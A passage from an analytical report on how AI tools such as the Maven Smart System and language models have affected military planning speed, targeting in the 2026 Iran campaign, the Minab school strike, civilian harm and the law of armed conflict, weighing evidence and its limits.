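This fits the DASH-3 result, in which people struggled with problems outside their training. But the officers who gain most from a model's help may also be the least able to check it. The artillery officer would probably spot a mistake about artillery, but might accept one about fuel supply. A headquarters could reduce this risk by having a supply officer review what the artillery officer produced with the model, though the review would take up some of the time saved.

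Many students struggled to get useful answers from the model and became frustrated, and teams often preferred to ask one another. Chapa and Cantu recommend training, prepared prompts and fixed points in the process at which a team must compare its work with the model's. Their study measured use, not performance, so it can't show whether this advice would help teams plan better.

A planner at U.S. Forces Japan, writing in War on the Rocks, describes a similar limit in real campaign planning. Language models greatly cut the time it took to draft and revise coherent plans, but planners still had to decide which objectives should come first when a force couldn't achieve all of them. In the flood case, a model could quickly write one plan prioritizing the clinic and another prioritizing the shelter, but the commander would still have to choose between them.

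### How sound are these trials?

A sound study of uplift needs a similar group working without AI, random assignment (or a balanced order, if the same people do both) and blind grading. The table shows which of these requirements were met by each trial that compared performance with and without AI.

| Trial | Compares people with AI to people without? | Balanced or random? | Blind grading reported? |
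|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | yes | no, always without AI first | no |
| DASH-2 | partly, but the headline figures describe the software | no, always without AI first | no |
| DASH-3 | no, software against people | no | no |
| MASH | one crew's recollection | no | no |
| Army mission analysis | yes, but two people against fourteen | random assignment not reported | no |
| Price and colleagues | yes | yes, balanced order | not needed, the simulator logged results |

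The DASH trials also changed the interface along with the AI, so some of the gain may come from a better interface. The developers had spent two weeks fitting their programs to scenarios much like the one in the final comparison, and the programs might have done worse on a new kind of problem.

The best-designed trial found no benefit. Price and colleagues varied the order in which participants worked with and without the language-model assistant, so practice couldn't favour either condition. Participants felt more rushed when they had the assistant, and they asked it an average of only about one substantial question per session. A trial with ten novices can't disprove the Air Force's gains, but it shows that credible advice can fail to help the people who receive it. Studies that only compare software with people can't detect this.

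The same problem affects a Brazilian pilot study described in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026). Four Air Force image analysts and a language-model system running on one offline computer took the same ten-question test on a technical manual. The analysts and the system both scored 8 out of 10, but the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average and the system took 7.1. No analyst has yet used the system in the study. Dantas and colleagues describe the results as a baseline and plan to compare manual work with AI-assisted work next.

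Larger experiments with military personnel have tested how people respond to AI advice, not how well they plan. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants tended to distrust its advice, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In another study, 236 West Point cadets were less than half as likely as members of the public to accept a mistaken AI recommendation, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The academy had put special emphasis on AI for a year, so the cadets may not be typical of the armed forces.

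No published trial appears to have randomly assigned military planning teams to work with or without a language model. The closest candidate is the unnamed organisation's trial that produced Scale AI's 36 percent figure.

Such a trial would be easier to run than the earlier figure of 27 planning cells per group suggests. Each team could plan twice, for two different scenarios, once with the model and once without, in random order. This removes much of the difference between strong and weak teams. If a team's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the number of teams needed to detect an effect of one standard deviation is

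$$n = \frac{2\,(1 - 0.5)\,(2.81 + 0.84)^2}{1^2} \approx 14$$

In practice it would take a few more, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. The Army's college already teaches its students in staff groups that carry out the same planning steps, so it could probably run the trial within one academic year.

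## Has AI raised the pace of real operations?

Evidence about the pace of real operations comes from exercises, official statements and press reports, and most of it concerns MSS.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps started in 2020, according to the U.S. Department of War. Participants practise the whole targeting process, from finding possible targets and ruling out unlawful ones to firing. They begin with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets.

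*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the corps had used MSS to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the 2003 cell drew on more than 2,000 staff. The study is based on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one exercise.

Probasco doesn't define "performance". If it means the number of targets handled in a day, each person in the smaller cell did the work of 100 people in the 2003 cell. If it means the time taken to handle a single target, the result is weak evidence that 20 people could handle the number of targets in a war. The 2003 cell also worked against a real enemy, while the corps fired at practice targets.

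The headcounts may not be comparable either. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, but the count of 20 probably doesn't include those engineers. Satellites, networks and computers had also improved in the two decades between the cells. A fairer test would compare the corps's cell with another 20 people working in 2023 without MSS.

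A large time saving is still plausible, because much of the older process was people passing information to one another by hand. One officer told C4ISRNet in 2024 that passing a target had taken longer in the early exercises but now took less than a minute. Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven draws on reporting from the same period, describes six points in the decision process at which people took part. She says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that computers were replacing people at three of them and a person was becoming a supervisor at one. Some of the time saving would remain even if the image recognition worked badly, and soldiers in the exercises did switch algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

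Language models probably contributed little or nothing to this result. Probasco's study describes computer vision, a map and software for approvals, and it came out three months before Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic. Later articles have nevertheless presented the result as coming from newer technology used in a real war. Tech Brew, for example, wrote that AI apparently helped cut the number of analysts from 2,000 to about 20 in the Iran war.

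Army leaders hope that MSS will eventually let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split these decisions equally and worked alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco reports no exercise that reached this goal.

### What the AI did in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a joint air campaign against Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The 38-day average was about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate. Klare reports the White House's 8 April breakdown, which includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

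Three senior officials have described AI's role in real operations on the record. Their statements appear in RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026), Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

| Claim | Who made it | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command | "advanced AI tools", not named |
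| Forces used MSS for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | the whole platform |
| Threat warnings reach aircrews in 2 or 3 seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes | Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command | machine learning, type not given |

Cooper added that people would always decide what to shoot and when. His claim about speed is plausible for some tasks, such as searching thousands of reports, but he didn't say which processes he meant or how much time AI saved between finding a target and striking it. When Breaking Defense asked what the activity in MSS had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the conflict.

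Conley's claim is the most specific of the three, and it concerns warnings to aircraft rather than targeting. An aircraft flying at 480 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in three seconds and 160 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning that takes 20 minutes may arrive after the aircraft has passed the threat. Conley said the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", as Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. Saving aircraft would be a real improvement in the outcome, but nobody outside the command can check the claim without a number or an account of the near misses.

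Press reports go further than the three officials in the table, none of whom described what Claude itself did. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that MSS, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also cites a Guardian report that the platform recommended weapons, taking stock levels into account, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder names no official as a source for these claims.

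These claims have grown as other writers repeated them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the Post for the claim that Central Command used Claude through MSS to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" on the first day. But 1,000 is the number of targets US forces struck, and the system reportedly suggested hundreds. A planner could also have put a site on the target list years before Claude existed, in which case Claude might only have summarised its file or moved it up the list.

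One published measure, token use, is specific to language models. Peak daily token use on MSS rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign, according to Breaking Defense, and at one point reached about 20 billion. Stanley put the number of users at just over 50,000 that May, which would make about 400,000 tokens each per day. Breaking Defense reports that a heavy user, such as a programmer, uses at most 250,000 a day. Agents or automatic reading of long documents therefore probably account for much of the total.

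So staffs were using language models heavily during the campaign. But the figure covers every MSS user, including those with no part in the war, and a model can use more tokens by rereading the same report without finding anything new. Use has continued to spread. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that MSS had more than 100,000 users by September.

In an October brief, xAI told a federal appeals court that the US military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) notes that the brief doesn't name the conflict and cites declarations already filed in the lower court. The brief therefore adds little to Stanley's sworn statement in June, and xAI filed it while trying to pause the lawsuit over its gas turbines.

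### Tenfold, then fivefold

The only published estimate of how much language models speed up targeting comes from one anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced computer-vision models for Maven. The official told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster, which would be a fiftyfold increase in total.

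Writers disagree about what the official was counting. GZERO Media (2026) reports that MSS could "process" about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day* says US forces went from "hitting" fewer than 100 a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says they could "identify and hit" 5,000.

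The campaign against Iran doesn't fit the versions about hitting targets. At 5,000 a day, US forces would have reached 13,000 targets in less than three days, but they took 38 days. The version about processing targets could still be right, because a staff might examine 5,000 possible targets, reject 4,000 and strike the other 1,000. Nobody has published how many targets the staff examined or rejected.

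According to GZERO Media, the older system could already process 1,000 targets a day without a language model. If so, computer vision alone could have supported roughly the first day's count, which many articles cite as proof of what Claude can do.

The tenfold claim implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, which can't have applied to a whole campaign with months of preparation. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. But according to the experts RTÉ cites, that day was only about twice the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003, which would put the 2003 figure at around 500. The limit of 100 may describe one headquarters, or only targets that analysts had to find and strike at short notice. A tenfold gain is believable in those settings, but not for the campaign as a whole.

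### What else could explain the pace?

A force can strike no more targets than its staff has ready, and no more than its aircraft and missiles can reach:

$$\text{strikes per day} \le \min(\text{targets ready},\ \text{targets that forces can reach})$$

In the flood case, suppose the five helicopters can make ten rescue trips a day, one family per trip, and the staff finds eight stranded families a day by answering the phone. An AI system that searches drone video raises that to 80. The staff is now ten times as productive, but the helicopters rescue ten families a day instead of eight, a gain of 25 percent. If the staff had already been finding ten families a day, the AI wouldn't have increased rescues at all.

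Finding targets was probably not the main limit on the pace of strikes on the first day in Iran. Airfields, factories and headquarters don't move, and armed forces prepare files on such sites long before a war. The United States and Israel had also fought Iran in June 2025, so their staffs had recent experience of the country. The strike on a school in Minab, which officials have linked to outdated intelligence, suggests that at least some first-day targets came from old files, though the number is not public.

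AI is more likely to have mattered in the following weeks. By then US forces had hit many of the fixed sites, and more of the work would have involved mobile launchers, damage assessment and repeat strikes. Klare describes MSS with Claude as able to review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If staffs used it that way, they may have kept up a rate of more than 300 a day that they couldn't have sustained otherwise. But the daily count also depends on crew fatigue, stocks and commanders' changing priorities, so it can't isolate the effect of faster target lists.

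Israeli strikes may also have raised the American strike rate, without any help from software, by removing defences that US aircraft would otherwise have had to deal with first. Some accounts also mix the two forces' results. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) includes Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, among the targets struck with the help of MSS, but according to The Decoder, Israeli missiles killed him.

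The unit behind the 13,000 figure is also unclear. The White House counted targets, while Breaking Defense and Kane and Chaudhry write of strikes. An airfield could be one target or thirty, depending on whether the staff lists each hangar separately. Any comparison with 2003 assumes that both staffs counted the same way.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the rate unprecedented for US precision strikes and "seemingly enabled" by AI. The Washington Post credited AI only "in part", according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), and Manson has said that the first-day figure "doesn't have to be because of AI". Manson's caution seems right for the first day. Over the whole campaign, a platform that replaced eight or nine separate systems probably saved some time, but the size of the gain is unknown, and the language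 model's share of it is even less clear.

The Pentagon could probably find out whether AI has raised the pace of its operations, because MSS should have records of when a target entered the system, who reviewed it and when someone approved it. Marine Corps staffs were not due to use Claude in MSS, so they might provide a comparison group for staffs that did the same work with Claude.

### Thirteen thousand targets and an unfinished war

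Even if AI accounted for the whole increase in pace, a count of targets doesn't show whether the strikes destroyed what they hit, whether Iran could replace it, or whether the losses changed what Iran's leaders did.

Cooper has said that US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. But in late November, almost nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Both accounts could be accurate, since a country can lose most of its missiles and still close a strait with the rest. The figure of 13,000 therefore doesn't show whether the campaign succeeded.

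In July, Cooper reportedly told officials in Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor cites Axios for this, which relied on unnamed sources. If the report is true, the war continued after the staff had worked through most of the list. Faster software could have helped them get through it sooner, but it couldn't have settled what the commander should do next.

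Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". It is hard to establish whether the software encouraged this. Commanders mistook long target lists for progress well before AI, and US doctrine already warns against it. However, a system that reports strikes by the hour but gives no information about the enemy's will to fight could make the mistake easier.

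### Venezuela, Ukraine and China

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. CSIS dates the operation to February, when news outlets reported that Claude had played a part. According to CSIS, the reports describe use through an unspecified Palantir system, which may or may not have been MSS. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* also mentions the reported use but doesn't describe what Claude did. Claude could have done anything from translating documents to helping plan the raid. The raid's success is no evidence that Claude made a difference, since US forces also took Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, into custody in January 1990 without a language model.

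The better-documented use of AI in Ukraine is American support with computer vision. The 18th Airborne Corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion in 2022. The United States used Maven to help Ukrainian forces locate Russian equipment, according to anonymous sources cited in *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in 2021–22 developers narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there. Manson told Hendrix that Maven was not yet good enough, although US officials found it very helpful. They also used it to analyse social media for signs that local people were losing the will to resist, which helped them decide where Ukraine most needed support.

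None of these accounts gives a figure for how much faster Ukrainian forces found or struck targets. General Chris Donahue, who pioneered Maven's use in Ukraine, expects such work to be automated eventually. The AI in Ukraine's drones is a separate matter because it steers a weapon rather than advising a staff.

The public evidence on China is mostly about its ambitions. The country's five-year plan for 2021–25 called for the armed forces to adopt "intelligent" technology faster. RUSI lists China among the countries whose armed forces have made AI integral to modernising their targeting, but gives no example, system or result. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no recent campaign whose pace could be compared with that of the campaign in Iran.

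## Does AI-assisted targeting reduce mistakes and civilian deaths?

Faster targeting could help civilians if staff use the time saved to check each target again, or harm them if staff use it to strike more targets. No published study compares civilian harm from similar strikes planned with and without AI, so the evidence comes from individual strikes, accuracy figures, psychology experiments and one before-and-after comparison in Somalia.

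### How AI could spare civilians

Old or missing information has caused some serious targeting mistakes. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had picked the wrong building, and the databases they checked still listed the embassy at its old address. In the mid-2010s, some target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

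Software could compare every file with recent satellite images, online maps and business listings, and flag any mismatches for a person to check. Suppose a list of 1,000 sites includes ten that have become schools or clinics, and a program flags 50 files, including eight of the ten. Analysts with 100 hours could spend two hours on each flagged file instead of six minutes on every file, and would probably catch all eight. No one would check the other two, so the program helps only if six-minute checks would have missed more than two of the ten.

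### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the campaign against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had been inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

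Published death tolls for the Minab strike differ. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), although the groups listed there add up to 155. Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165, and Klare gives more than 170. The mission also gave a combined toll of at least 178, which includes a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

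The main US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff still update much of it by hand. American records classified the school as a naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in another tool, but that tool wasn't linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders, The Decoder reports. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. MIDB's replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020.

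The images that planners used were reportedly seven years old, but their age alone doesn't explain the mistake, because images from 2019 should already have shown a wall that appeared by 2016. Someone had to compare them with older images to see that the wall was new. An internet search might also have identified the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

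### The checks that didn't catch it

Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign. It's unclear whether it also asked for vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder describes vetting as optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

The software may also have given a warning. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, the military already had a basic version of the automatic flag that supporters of AI want, and a more accurate flag would have helped only if officials had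 acted on it.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm didn't assess the school before the strike, according to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg reporting. The Pentagon had launched a programme for this work in 2022, which included mapping where civilians are before an attack. The administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to figures that The Intercept (2026) attributes to Admiral Cooper. Senators wrote in a letter that the Pentagon also removed such specialists from teams that develop targets (Office of Senator Luján, 2026).

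Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but programme staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian casualties in Iran. The more cautious view seems right for the school in Minab. A specialist who relied on the target database would also have seen a military building, though someone mapping civilian activity in the area would have had a fair chance of noticing a school with more than a hundred pupils. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the Pentagon has turned to AI in place of the staff it cut.

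### Did Maven cause the mistake?

Albergotti, relying on former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blames the people who gathered and reviewed the intelligence. The base was a fixed site, probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. If reviewers had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images, so on this account more use of AI might have prevented the strike.

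Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, described a larger role for MSS. According to EconoTimes' report of their account, military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and MSS then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much, and that MSS had cut the work of drawing up target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision.

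Both accounts can be true, because MSS passed on a mistake that people had left in the records. It is less clear whether a slower process would have caught it. Defense One (2026) argued in March that the strike showed MSS had let targeting move faster than people could validate each step. But staff had reviewed the building several times and missed the change, so more time with the same records might not have helped. MSS may also have saved time mostly on copying and sorting information. The ignored alerts are better evidence that haste mattered, although officials can rush without AI.

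Little evidence connects a language model to the mistake. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame. It also reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with MSS and other software to identify points of interest. None of these accounts shows that Claude handled the school's file.

### The inquiry and the UN mission's finding

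Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that by July, leaders still hadn't ordered the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence. Members of Congress told CNN that a general from outside Central Command had submitted a first version of the wider inquiry's report in April and that the command had held it since then (CNN article, carried by Egypt Independent).

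Cooper told Congress in May that the strike "correlated" with an American attack, but as of late September the military had not officially accepted responsibility. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to delay publishing the inquiry until after the November midterm elections. A week later the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The report could show who vetted the site, what alerts they saw and how long they spent on the file. Without it, outsiders have to rely on conflicting accounts from anonymous sources.

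In September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes. That standard is lower than the proof required in a criminal trial. EconoTimes describes the crime at Minab as attacking a civilian object, while Shalev describes it as launching an indiscriminate attack. These are different crimes, and the accounts may have mixed up the findings on Minab and Lamerd. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Legal responsibility for the strike is a separate question from whether AI contributed to it.

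Central Command has since made dozens of changes to MSS with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

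These changes address the failures at Minab directly, but MSS still can't correct the official databases. If an analyst corrects a mistake in MSS but nobody updates the database, other staff could later retrieve the same wrong record. No one has published how many mistakes the new flags have caught, or how many alerts staff dismiss.

### Why people accept a wrong recommendation

The excessive trust that Bloomberg's sources described is automation bias, which experiments show can lead people to miss problems a computer doesn't point out and to follow its wrong recommendations. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 80 students did a simulated flying task. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the problems it failed to point out, compared with 3 percent for students without it.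 Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

A planner could make either mistake with a target list, by not looking closely at a site the software doesn't flag or by discounting a map that shows a school at a site it recommends. But the students were using a simulator, where their mistakes wouldn't have killed anyone, and officers in a war may behave differently.

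In a much larger study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI, and they could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more and levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

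A short introduction to AI could therefore make a staff more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Results from West Point cadets suggest that longer training may help. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so their study can't show how training would change a given person's behavior.

### How accurate was Maven's computer vision?

The published accuracy figures for Maven's computer vision are old, and current models are probably better. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Livingstone. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's book, reports that the first models'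 accuracy was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent.

A less accurate system can still identify more objects correctly. For example, if Maven labels 1,000 objects at 60 percent accuracy, it gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Analysts who only have time to label 200 objects at 84 percent accuracy get 168 right and 32 wrong. The software correctly identifies over three times as many objects but makes more than twelve times as many mistakes, which someone has to catch. The kind of mistake also matters. Overlooking a military truck may put the force at a disadvantage, while labelling a school bus as a military truck could get the children on it killed.

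Correctly detecting a vehicle doesn't establish that it is a lawful target. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger called Barakat, who lost an arm, told NPR that he and the two men killed were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the deadly mistake was about who was in it.

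### Somalia before and after Maven

The only published comparison of civilian deaths before and after Maven comes from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept. In November 2026 they compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Maven used computer vision, which its developers had first trained on drone footage from Somalia. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

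| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | higher |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The first period had only 64 strikes, so chance could easily explain the change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5.

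Other changes could explain the rest. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly exempted parts of Somalia from a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded US special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that "the burden of proof as to who could be targeted" had changed dramatically. The administration also let more junior commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules were in force for about nine months of the "before" period, so that period doesn't show what would have happened under the old rules.

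The counts are also uncertain. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the data on strikes before 2019, and it has become harder to tell which country carried out a strike. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of strikes Maven assisted is classified.

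The US military may be unable to tell whether AI makes its strikes safer, because it may not record which strikes used AI. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped to identify targets in the same wave of more than 85 strikes. When reporters asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the military had used AI, then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

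Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. This is fair, but the same data can't show that Maven increased harm either. According to Bot Mutiny, Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed claims about how quickly people approve AI-generated targets come from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli army has used two systems, neither of which is known to rely on a language model. One of them, the Gospel, uses machine learning to propose targets, mainly buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, that the Gospel produced 100 in one day, and that the army attacked about half of those 100.

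The other system, Lavender, marked people for their apparent links to Hamas, and at one stage it had marked 37,000. An Israeli intelligence source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", according to Airwars. The magazine +972, which first published the claims in April 2024, reported that officers mostly used those seconds to check that the target was a man. It also reported that the army had approved Lavender after a sample check found it about 90 percent accurate. If that accuracy held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly, and checking their sex would have caught few of these errors.

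The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition. The army's rules may require this even if some officers spent only 20 seconds on it. Outsiders can't tell how common such short reviews were, because reports of them come from a few anonymous sources.

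The accounts also do not show whether Lavender's mistakes killed more or fewer people than Israeli analysts' mistakes would have without it. The same sources said that commanders accepted more civilian deaths per strike than in earlier wars, which would have raised the death toll whatever software the army used. The accounts do suggest that an officer's approval can become a formality when a system supplies names faster than staff can investigate them.

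### How many people would proper checks take?

Suppose that a staff wants two people to spend half an hour each on every target. For 1,000 targets, about as many as US forces struck on the first day in Iran, the work comes to

$$1{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 1{,}000 \ \text{person-hours}, \qquad \frac{1{,}000}{24} \approx 42 \ \text{people}$$

That is 42 people working without pause for a day, or 84 people each working a 12-hour shift. At one person-hour each, Lavender's 37,000 names would need 37,000 person-hours. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them in about 206 hours.

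These checks don't all have to happen on the day of the strike. Before a campaign, seven people working ordinary hours could check 1,000 fixed sites in a month. In Minab, the wall had been there for about a decade. Shortly before the campaign, software could look for sites that had changed since the check, and people would need to review only those again.

Early checks cannot cover a mobile launcher that a drone finds on the tenth day of the campaign. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so new checks on every target, at one person-hour each, would take 43 people working eight hours a day. A team of ten, the former size of Central Command's civilian-harm team, could check 80 targets a day. One person could give 16 targets a day a single review each. Using AI to find targets faster therefore requires more people to check them, unless AI also speeds up the checks without making them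 worse.

A second reviewer may catch fewer mistakes than expected if both reviewers rely on the same information. If each reviewer misses one in five wrong files, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. But if both read the same outdated record, they may both miss the error every time. This may be why several reviews of the building in Minab failed. The second reviewer could start from a current map or a recent image, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer.

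## What must a commander verify before acting on AI advice?

The rules on attacks are the same whether a target came from a language model, a satellite image or an informant. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, says any use of force involving AI must comply with that law. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds 174 states.

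### The rules on attacks

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack combatants and military objectives, but not civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that the enemy abandoned last year probably fails both tests. IHL has no separate category for "dual-use" objects, such as bridges and power stations that soldiers and civilians both depend on. Like any other object, each is a civilian object unless it passes both tests.

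The Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if it is doubtful whether they are one. If it is doubtful whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

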